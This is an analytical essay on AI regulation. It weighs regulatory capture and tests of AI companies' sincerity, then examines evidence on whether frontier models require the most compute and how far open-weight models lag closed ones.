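Moss and Carpenter call regulatory capture weak when the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong when the public is worse off. Suppose a testing law prevents $10 billion of expected harm and costs $2 billion to comply with. If the law also favours large companies, and this costs $3 billion in lost competition, the public is still $5 billion better off than with no law. If the lost competition costs $9 billion, the public is $1 billion worse off. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

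Without an estimate of B, which depends largely on the size of the risks, nobody can tell whether a tilted law is worse than no law. R Street's argument falls short here. It holds that AI safety laws create opportunities for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks" and concludes that private governance may be preferable.

### Is AI especially prone to capture, and in which direction?

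Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture, according to the abstract that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Metcalf describes capture in moral terms, as the use of regulation by the powerful to enrich themselves unjustly, and complains that few authors have raised the alarm. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Metcalf for three features that make an industry easy prey, all of which AI has:

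- The technology changes fast.
- Regulators know much less about it than the companies do. Agencies struggle to hire specialists, and even a specialist may not know how companies use their systems in practice.
- A few companies hold most of the resources, and each has far more at stake in a new law than any single voter.

Regulators therefore turn to the companies for expertise. According to Dickinson, the companies often promote their own internal practices as the standard for everyone, knowing that competitors with different designs or less money will struggle to meet it.

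These features make capture easier, but they don't show that it has happened. Moss and Carpenter summarise work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who found that in complex fields policy can seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because regulators need information that only the companies have.

Metcalf's point about resources also counts against the argument for having few developers, because five rich developers could probably influence their overseer more easily than fifty with modest resources.

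Companies can appeal to safety to avoid rules as well as to obtain them. Yew and Judge point out that developers describe the testing of AI models in two ways. They treat the tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, in which companies promise certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. This makes the commitments look sufficient. But developers also make binding law look premature by calling the science "nascent", as OpenAI did in 2023 and Amodei did in 2024 when he advised California not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early".

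Developers who favour openness also make arguments that could be self-serving. Google asked the European Union to exempt open-source software from the AI Act, arguing that such software is important to innovation, and the final Act exempts most of it. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, sought open-source exceptions in the California bill.

Yew and Judge show that these arguments benefit the companies that make them, but not that the arguments are pretexts. They don't say that the safety practices protect no one, or that it is false to call the science immature. The two descriptions also don't strictly contradict each other. A company can rewrite its own testing policy in a week, whereas a legislature may need years to correct a bad law, so a test could be good enough for a company policy but not for a law.

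A critic who combined R Street's argument with Yew and Judge's could accuse a company of self-interest whatever it did. The critic could treat support for regulation as an attempt to keep out competitors and opposition as an attempt to avoid legal constraints.

Dean Ball thinks the record contradicts the suspicion that AI companies want regulatory moats. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he writes that in recent decades the technology industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats". He accepts that regulatory capture happens, and thinks it often arises without corruption, as regulators come to defer to the firms' expertise. He also worries that lawyers, doctors, schools and media companies could press a central AI regulator to hold back products that compete with them.

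Ball's support for his historical claim is thin, a footnote saying that large technology firms have tended to exploit existing rules instead of seeking new barriers, with Amazon's handling of antitrust law as the example. Still, other researchers lean the same way. Moss and Carpenter judge that across American industry, pressure to weaken regulation is now probably much more common than efforts to expand it. The 17 experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* worried mainly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that put too much weight on certain goals. AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit known patterns of capture in 100 articles published around four policy events, though fitting a pattern falls well short of showing intent and effect.

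Ball's observation is a reason to initially doubt that any given technology firm wants a moat. It is weaker evidence about a firm that is already asking for regulation, because that firm is an exception to the habit he describes. The firm may be asking because it is worried, or because it has noticed that this rule would benefit it.

### Six tests

To be any use, a test has to be one that a company could either pass or fail, and it has to apply to Nvidia and Meta as much as to Anthropic. These six qualify:

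1. Accuracy on independent data: the claim holds up on data that the speaker neither produced nor chose.
2. Fit between the proposed rule and the stated risk: the rule covers everyone who poses the risk, including the speaker, and burdens others no more than the risk requires.
3. Consistency between public and private positions: the speaker tells legislators, investors, customers and colleagues the same thing.
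4. Support for rules that cost the speaker: the speaker backs rules that serve its stated aim even when it would lose by them.
5. Revision when evidence changes: the speaker changes position when the facts behind it change, including when the new position is unwelcome.
6. Agreement by people with nothing to gain: well-informed people without a stake in the claim reach the same conclusion.

Of the six tests, only accuracy bears directly on whether the claim is true. If independent data show that nobody reaches the frontier without vast compute, the feasibility claim is true even if every company making it fails the other five.

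Stigler's remark about the tariff was a test of whether a rule fits its stated purpose. If the stated risk is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a well-fitting rule would cover any model with that ability and exempt weaker models, whoever made them. Poor fit can have innocent causes, since legislators compromise and regulators have to rely on things they can measure. It becomes suspicious when every mismatch favours the company that proposed the rule.

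Checking whether people use an argument consistently can expose insincerity and selective use. The most useful documents are those in which a false statement carries a legal penalty, such as a stock-market prospectus or evidence in court. Outsiders seldom see private messages, and people who leak them choose which ones to leak. The test also cannot detect motivated reasoning, because people who have convinced themselves of a convenient belief will repeat it to everyone.

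Checking whether people revise their positions is better at catching that. A person who opposes binding rules because the science of testing is immature has in effect promised to support them once it matures. Amodei used that argument in 2024, and by June 2026 he was asking for compulsory third-party testing, which is at least a move in the right direction. The test works best when speakers say in advance what would change their minds, and revisions that always suit the speaker count for very little. The test applies equally to a company that says releasing open-weight models is safe.

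Agreement among interest groups helped to overturn a textbook case of regulatory capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to American broadcasters. Historians commonly attribute this to quiet influence by existing stations, which wanted to keep competitors out. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence of improper influence by broadcasters, according to Moss and Carpenter's summary of their study. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected reception quality.

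People without a stake in AI are harder to find. Ten of the 17 experts in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* said that industry influences policy by capturing academics. Yew and Judge note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help pay for a fund that supports independent safety researchers, and that Meta gives universities grants for work on evaluations. Even without money changing hands, regulators can absorb an industry's outlook until they sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. And if ten academics all rely on one company's unpublished data, their agreement is roughly as much evidence as one academic's opinion. Support from people who would *lose* if the claim were true is better evidence than support from neutral people.

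### How far support for a rule should move an observer

The value of costly support is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a company that says it cares about safety is sincere. After seeing the company support a rule, the observer should update as follows:

new odds of sincerity = old odds × P(support if sincere) ÷ P(support if insincere)

Let an insincere company support a rule that helps it with probability 0.9, and a sincere company with probability 0.6, since a sincere company will sometimes think the rule is bad policy. Let an insincere company support a rule that hurts it with probability 0.05, and a sincere one with probability 0.4. These figures are only illustrative. For an observer who starts undecided, at 50%, the results are:

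| What the company does | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Odds of sincerity multiply by | New probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a rule that helps it | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Does not support a rule that helps it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 80% |
| Supports a rule that hurts it | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |
| Does not support a rule that hurts it | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 39% |

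A company's support for a rule that suits it barely changes the odds that it is sincere, so critics who point to such support have shown very little. The same is true of critics who point out that a company fought a rule that would have hurt it. Support for a rule that would hurt the company raises the odds of sincerity eightfold, but an observer who began with a 10% belief in its sincerity would still end at only 47%.

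A company whose leaders let their interests shape their reasoning would behave much like an insincere one, because they would sincerely believe that most costly rules are unwise. A low score therefore cannot show whether the leaders are lying or engaging in wishful thinking.

The eightfold figure also depends on insincere companies rarely supporting rules that hurt them, and a strategic company can change that. Once it knows that observers admire costly support, it may look for cheap ways to offer it. An insincere company gains from supporting a rule if

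R > q × c

where R is what the good reputation is worth, q is how much its support raises the chance that the rule passes, and c is what the rule would cost it. Say the rule would cost $100 million and the reputation is worth $5 million. If the company's support raises the chance of passage by 20 percentage points, the expected cost is $20 million and insincere support does not pay. If the bill is almost certain to fail and support adds only two points, the expected cost is $2 million and it does. The company can get the same effect by praising a bill in public while its lobbyists work to weaken it in private.

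If such tactics raised the probability that an insincere company supports a costly rule from 0.05 to 0.3, seeing a company support the rule would multiply the odds that it is sincere by only 1.3. An undecided observer's estimate that the company is sincere would rise from 50% to 57%. Support is much harder to fake when the vote is close and the company might sway it.

A rule that appears to cost a company money may also benefit it overall. Suppose compliance costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of sales for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 20% for one with $50 million. If the smaller company gives up, the larger one may gain more from new customers than it spends on compliance. In that case, its support for the rule belongs in the first row of the table.

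## Does reaching the frontier require the most compute?

So far, developers with a small fraction of the leaders' compute have followed the frontier but not led it. This supports a narrow form of the feasibility claim, but the best statistical evidence ends in early 2025 and partly depends on guesses about how much compute closed models used.

### How much of frontier performance comes from compute

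Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference in performance came from compute and how much from better methods. Their main measure was MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with scores adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. To estimate a model's training compute, they multiplied its parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. They fitted this equation:

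ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for points being harder to gain near 0% or 100%. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it captures methods that spread across the field. The developer term captures whatever one company consistently does better than others, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to each model.

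They estimated β at 0.79, which means that ten times the compute would lift a model from a score of 50% to about 69%. Any other term converts into an equivalent amount of compute:

gain = 10^(term ÷ β)

For models released from mid-2024 onwards, the period term is 0.69, which means that matching them with the methods of early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute.

That is small compared with the growth in compute. The best model at the start of the data was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%. The best at the end was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85% and used roughly 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the older model's performance to compute and 88% of the newer one's, which they summarise as 80–90% at the frontier. Between the two models, the log-odds rose by 2.5. More compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the entire rise. Shared progress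 added 0.7 and company-specific methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency took away 1.3.

Below the frontier, however, later models have matched earlier ones with far less compute. Google's Flan-UL2 used 10^23.1 FLOP to score about 15%, while Nvidia's later Minitron 4B used 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Mertens and colleagues mention a reduction of nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included, but they don't publish the analysis behind that figure. Some of these reductions may come from distillation, because what they call "secret sauce" includes the use of teacher models, and the compute used to train a teacher isn't counted towards its student. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After controlling for release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th.

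This evidence fits the possibility that any given capability takes less compute over time, even as reaching a new one first takes more. Among evidence from people who do not work for a developer, it is also the best available support for the feasibility claim, but it has serious limits.

The analysis rests mainly on one benchmark, although a mathematics test gave similar results, with an 11-fold shared gain and about three-quarters of frontier performance attributed to compute. It also leaves out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data did not include the compute such models use while they answer. This exclusion matters a lot because the largest model in the data, GPT-4.5, was not at the frontier. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4.5 scored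 2.09. That was slightly below the 2.16 of o1-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released five months earlier, and well below o3 at 2.51. When Mertens and colleagues put the reasoning models back in, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

The compute figures are also uncertain. OpenAI has not disclosed how large GPT-4.5 is, so the 5,000-fold growth depends on an outsider's estimate. Mertens and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without such estimates. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, with about 80 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. They report that compute was still the dominant factor.

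This check is weaker than it looks. It uses 10^25.8 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about 16 times Epoch AI's figure for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on top of V3. The figure is probably too high because the calculation counted all of V3's parameters, although V3 uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. By Epoch AI's figure, V3 had only about five times the compute of Llama 2 70B. If each tenfold increase in compute raises log-odds by 0.79, compute would then explain about 0.55 of a 1.84 rise, or 30%. Correcting the data would also change β, so 30% is only a rough estimate. Still, the finding that compute explains most of frontier performance seems to depend heavily on GPT-4.5, the model whose compute is least certain.

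### Why better methods have helped large developers more

Researchers measure the value of a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. With a gain of 10, a training run that used to cost $100 million would cost $10 million.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an influential early estimate, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Taken at face value, this was encouraging for small developers, who could apparently do in 2023 what would have taken about 22,000 times their compute at the start of that period.

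In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where such a gain could have come from. They began with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement from a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements they removed, such as newer ways to normalise signals inside the network or encode word order, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from a new architecture, gave an expected 21.7-fold gain over older models. The measured gain was only 7.9-fold, because the improvements overlap. Even with estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

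Gundlach and colleagues explain the missing gain by saying that some methods work better the more compute they have. Before 2017, the standard language model was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time. The Transformer, which processes many tokens at once, then replaced it. They trained both at several sizes and found that the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a fairly undemanding loss, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023, they estimate a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to an early type of Transformer.

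A growing gain is what one would expect if the two methods follow power laws with different exponents. Suppose that, after subtracting the part of the loss that no method can remove, the old method's loss is a × C^(−b) and the new one's is a′ × C^(−b′). Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a ÷ a′)^(1 ÷ b′) × C^(1 − b ÷ b′)

If b and b′ are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same for everyone. If b′ is larger, loss falls faster with compute under the new method, and the gain rises with C. Using the growth rates Gundlach and colleagues give, ten times the compute roughly doubles the gain from moving to Transformers.

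Gundlach and colleagues calculated a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of their estimated gain came from the Transformer and from better rules for dividing compute between parameters and data. At a tiny budget of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only 20-fold. They conclude that progress in methods has benefited developers with more compute more than it has benefited smaller ones.

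If two developers both use Transformers and one has a tenth of the other's compute, the smaller one still needs exactly ten times its current compute to match the larger one. But that extra compute would bring a bigger improvement than it would have with LSTMs. Scale also affects discovery, since a method that helps only in large runs can look unimpressive in the small trials that a poorer developer can afford.

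The figures of Mertens and colleagues show a hint of the same pattern. Their coefficients imply a shared gain of about 50 for the 61 larger models from major developers, against 7.5 for all models. The figure of 50 is very imprecise because it is based on so few models.

Gundlach and colleagues trained models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. DeepSeek-R1 uses more than a thousand times as many for each token. Their results for 2023 are therefore extrapolations across several orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the results. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, that they did not test improvements in data, and that their study stops in 2023.

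The omission of data is probably the most important of these. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with every combination of public methods and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, they found a 12-fold gain from better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models. Anyone could have had these gains, since the methods and data were public. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists methods used by DeepSeek and Moonshot that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including designs with hundreds of specialised sub-networks, only a few of them active at a time, a more compact way to store what the model has read, and training that predicts several tokens at once. Chinese companies with relatively little compute published these methods, so anyone arguing that progress in methods favours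 large developers has to take them into account.

The two MIT papers also aren't independent confirmations, because Neil Thompson co-wrote both. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures funded the study of algorithmic progress, and Microsoft, which sells compute, helped fund two of its authors. None of this discredits the results, and Mertens and colleagues published their data and code so that others can check their work.

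### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete with them. The ratio is realistic, since in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A developer in that position could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or distil their models. Whichever approach it chooses must help it more than it helps the leaders, because an improvement that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

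Poorer developers might be more inventive, because a shortage of compute forces them to economise, while a leader may hesitate to risk an enormous training run on an untried idea. But testing ideas takes compute, which the leaders have, and they can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI points out that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. This history is suggestive but not conclusive, because rich laboratories may have made discoveries that did not require their wealth.

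Developers have copied leading AI systems within months, sometimes with less compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, with little public information. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, and may have used about half the compute. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute.

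However, a developer that learns a new method on the day a model comes out may still need three months to train its own, and the leaders keep improving their models in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap in compute.

Distillation looks more promising because the follower gains from work the leader has already paid for. It also needs little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, if Anthropic's accusations are right.

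The savings from distillation are harder to estimate. R1's outputs helped a model with 32 billion parameters score 94% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's own 97%. But a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29% on a harder mathematics competition, where R1 scored 80%. Epoch AI also cites Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can produce several-fold savings across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

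Suppose the saving is threefold. Taking the leader's compute as 1, the follower's effective compute is

0.1 × 3 = 0.3

The leader is still ahead by a factor of 3.3. If loss falls as C^(−0.05), the follower's loss would be about 6% higher than the leader's, compared with 12% without distillation. To catch up, the follower would need a further 3.3-fold advantage that the leader lacks.

It might find some of that advantage in how it divides its compute. The tenfold gap is in total spending, and the gap in final training runs can be smaller because developers spend most of their research compute on experiments. Suppose the leader puts 10% of its research compute into final training runs, as Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI did in 2024, and the follower puts in 23%, as MiniMax did. The follower's final runs would then use 0.23 times as much compute as the leader's, and a threefold gain from distillation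 would raise that to the equivalent of 0.69 times. A follower that could skip nearly all experiments might draw level with the leader on this measure. But Z.ai put only 12% into final runs, which suggests that followers cannot usually skip so many, and a developer that only copies and distils would find it hard to get ahead.

Epoch AI also cautions that a distilled model may do well on the benchmarks its makers had in mind and worse elsewhere. It adds that reasoning across many kinds of task seems to need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own trial and error, so a follower would still have to do some of that training. Epoch AI concludes that poorer developers probably cannot make up a tenfold gap at the frontier, but it does not rule out that they could and calls its evidence limited.

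### What DeepSeek-R1 showed

DeepSeek-R1 is the hardest case for the feasibility claim. It nearly matched o1 on some benchmarks, apparently with about a tenth of the training compute, and many people concluded that reaching the frontier now took little compute.

Much of the excitement was about a cost figure of roughly $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 calculated it by pricing about 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. The figure is plausible. At the same price and 25% utilisation, Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 converts to 4.5 million chip-hours, or $9 million, and better utilisation would lower the cost.

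But the figure covered only the final training of V3. It left out earlier research and failed experiments, staff, and the reinforcement learning that later turned V3 into R1. Because it used a rental price, it also did not show what DeepSeek had to spend on chips before it could start. The figure is therefore a fair estimate of what V3's final run cost, but not of what a newcomer would have to spend to match DeepSeek. Epoch AI likewise thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

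R1 still looks impressive when compared with o1's final run instead of OpenAI's total spending. But the tenfold difference depends on a guess about o1, and DeepSeek already knew from o1 that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek may also have trained on other developers' outputs. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases that suggests DeepSeek used text from OpenAI's models and later from Google's Gemini, but is unsure how much weight to give the analysis.

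So R1 shows that a company can come close to the frontier without having the most compute, but not that it can push the frontier forward. To show that, a developer with far less compute would have to take the lead without distilling a leader's model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which ranked second on one index when it came out in October 2026, has come closer than R1 did, but nobody can say whether it meets that test without knowing how much compute Moonshot had and how far it relied on distillation.

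### If the leaders keep their best methods private

Until recently, outsiders had little data on how fast the leaders' own methods were improving. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave a record of the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

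*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) plots loss for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

More compute alone is unlikely to explain a sevenfold faster fall in loss. With an unchanged method, the logarithm of compute would have to grow about seven times as fast. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had been growing fourfold a year, it would have had to start growing 4^7-fold, or about 16,000-fold, a year. Better methods or better data must have contributed, unless OpenAI's progress before 2026 had been unusually slow.

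The default explanation for the faster fall in loss, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute to draw on. This is consistent with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If gw is right, the faster fall is partly a one-off catch-up and is weaker evidence about the future. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion, which he doubts, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and he notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

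Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as the overall open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. A large part of recent progress therefore came from outside pretraining. This helps followers if they can learn those later steps with little compute, but hurts them if reinforcement learning comes to need as much compute as pretraining.

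Suppose, though, that the leaders really have begun to find better methods much faster, and do not share them. Every private gain widens the gap. In the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the compute and a threefold gain from distillation had 0.3 of the leader's effective compute. If the leader also had a private method worth a factor of five, the follower would have

0.1 × 3 ÷ 5 = 0.06

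The gap would then be about 17-fold, wider than the tenfold gap in compute with which the follower began.

Compute might help leaders keep such an advantage. If important methods show their value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, poorer developers will struggle to rediscover them. Epoch AI expects that leaders will increasingly use their best models to speed up research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

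But private methods would also change the feasibility claim, because compute would no longer be the only barrier. A newcomer with as many chips as OpenAI could still fall well short. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient, which suggests that large amounts of compute do not guarantee good methods. Secret methods are also a less durable barrier than data centres, because researchers change jobs. If one of them took a method that made compute ten times as effective to a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, that developer could match what the leader had been able to do without it.

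A leader that sells access to its best model also shares some of the benefit of its secret methods, because followers can train their own models on its outputs without knowing how it was made. The leader can prevent this by keeping its strongest models to itself or limiting them to selected customers, a possibility that Epoch AI raises. There may be good safety reasons to do so, but if the leader then told governments that few could reach the frontier, its own restrictions would be part of the reason.

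Outsiders cannot yet tell how much of the barrier is of this kind. A plot of loss against release date does not show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. If OpenAI published the training compute of each of the 13 models alongside its loss, others could calculate the gain in efficiency directly. If Anthropic and Google did the same, outsiders could see whether the leading companies were making the same gains or each keeping different ones to itself.

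## How long do frontier capabilities stay out of others' reach?

Recent estimates mostly put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. During those months, a few companies decide who can use a new capability. Afterwards, anyone can download a model that has it, though very few organisations could have built one.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of this lag, and Raschka has made others. Two government testing bodies also report results, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

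| Source | Date | What it compared with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
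| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is an average. For each day of the period, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. An open-weight model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of simulations that resampled the benchmark results, so it could count even if its actual score was lower. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

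The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. It averaged 8 points, and according to Epoch AI the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that pace, the frontier takes almost seven months to advance 8 points.

Raschka measures the lag of an open-weight model by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. The lag was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, so estimates made on release days understate how far open-weight models usually lag. Release-day lags also show little trend, with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

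These figures show how long ago frontier models first reached the level open-weight models are at now, but not how long today's leader will stay ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index. Nobody will know how long Fable's score stayed out of reach until an open-weight model matches it.

Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed models that began each new phase of AI development. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which began the reasoning phase. In the current agent phase, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers conclude that the catch-up time halves with each phase, but it fell by only 29% to 44% in the latest one, and there have been only three phases.

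In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (February 2026) thought the lag between open and closed models was holding steady at about six months, and expected it to stay between six and nine months. He develops open models and calls himself one of their biggest advocates, so his view that they are not closing the gap counts for more than the same view from a closed developer.

Estimates of the lag depend at least as much on the choice of tests as on the method. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro appeared to match closed models only two months old. It scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, close to the 96% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but on an unpublished programming test it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can train a model towards questions they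 have seen. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which would make its estimate of the lag too short.

DeepSeek benefits if customers think it is only two months behind, and independent data did not support that figure. The US government has an interest in an American lead, but CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance.

It is unclear whether the lag is longer in cybersecurity than overall. Epoch AI estimates 6–7 months in cybersecurity and four in general, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 (2026) found that model about six months behind overall and four in cybersecurity. AISI found a lag of four months on short tasks and up to seven on long simulated attacks that a model must plan and carry out alone. For most of 2025, AISI's range was 6–10 months. Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to the news site The Decoder.

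Jumps in frontier capabilities make all of these figures less reliable as forecasts. Epoch AI put Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. AISI warned that its results were not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match that jump. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 but still well behind the newest closed models.

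The estimates also start from a closed model's release, though its developer may have had it for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for a recent Anthropic model. If an open-weight model took 93 days after release to match that Anthropic model, Anthropic would have had the capability for nearly seven months and its customers for three.

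### From the data centre to the desktop

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was 6.3 months on Artificial Analysis's index, just over seven months on two tests of academic knowledge, and 12.4 months on a ranking based on users' preferences. Epoch AI assumed that users compress a model to about half a byte per parameter, which lets Nvidia's RTX 5090 card hold about 40 billion parameters. It cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

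The only update is a forecast in *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) that the same card will run a model of GLM-5.2's class in roughly 18 months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. If Osman is right, that level of capability will take about two years to reach a desktop, twice the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

The best open-weight models have become far too large for one card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At half a byte per parameter, the model would take up about 1,500 gigabytes, the memory of some 47 such cards. Although anyone may download it, few people own a machine that can run it.

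### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

A short lag might seem to show that having the most compute brings little advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why a capability can spread quickly while the same developers stay in front. They adapted their model from Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, who had made a similar argument about data. A model's performance p depends on how much money i its developer spends on training compute:

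p = a(h(i))

Here h converts money into FLOP at current chip prices, and a converts FLOP into performance with current methods. As both improve, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more organisations can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the leaders advance further (the performance effect).

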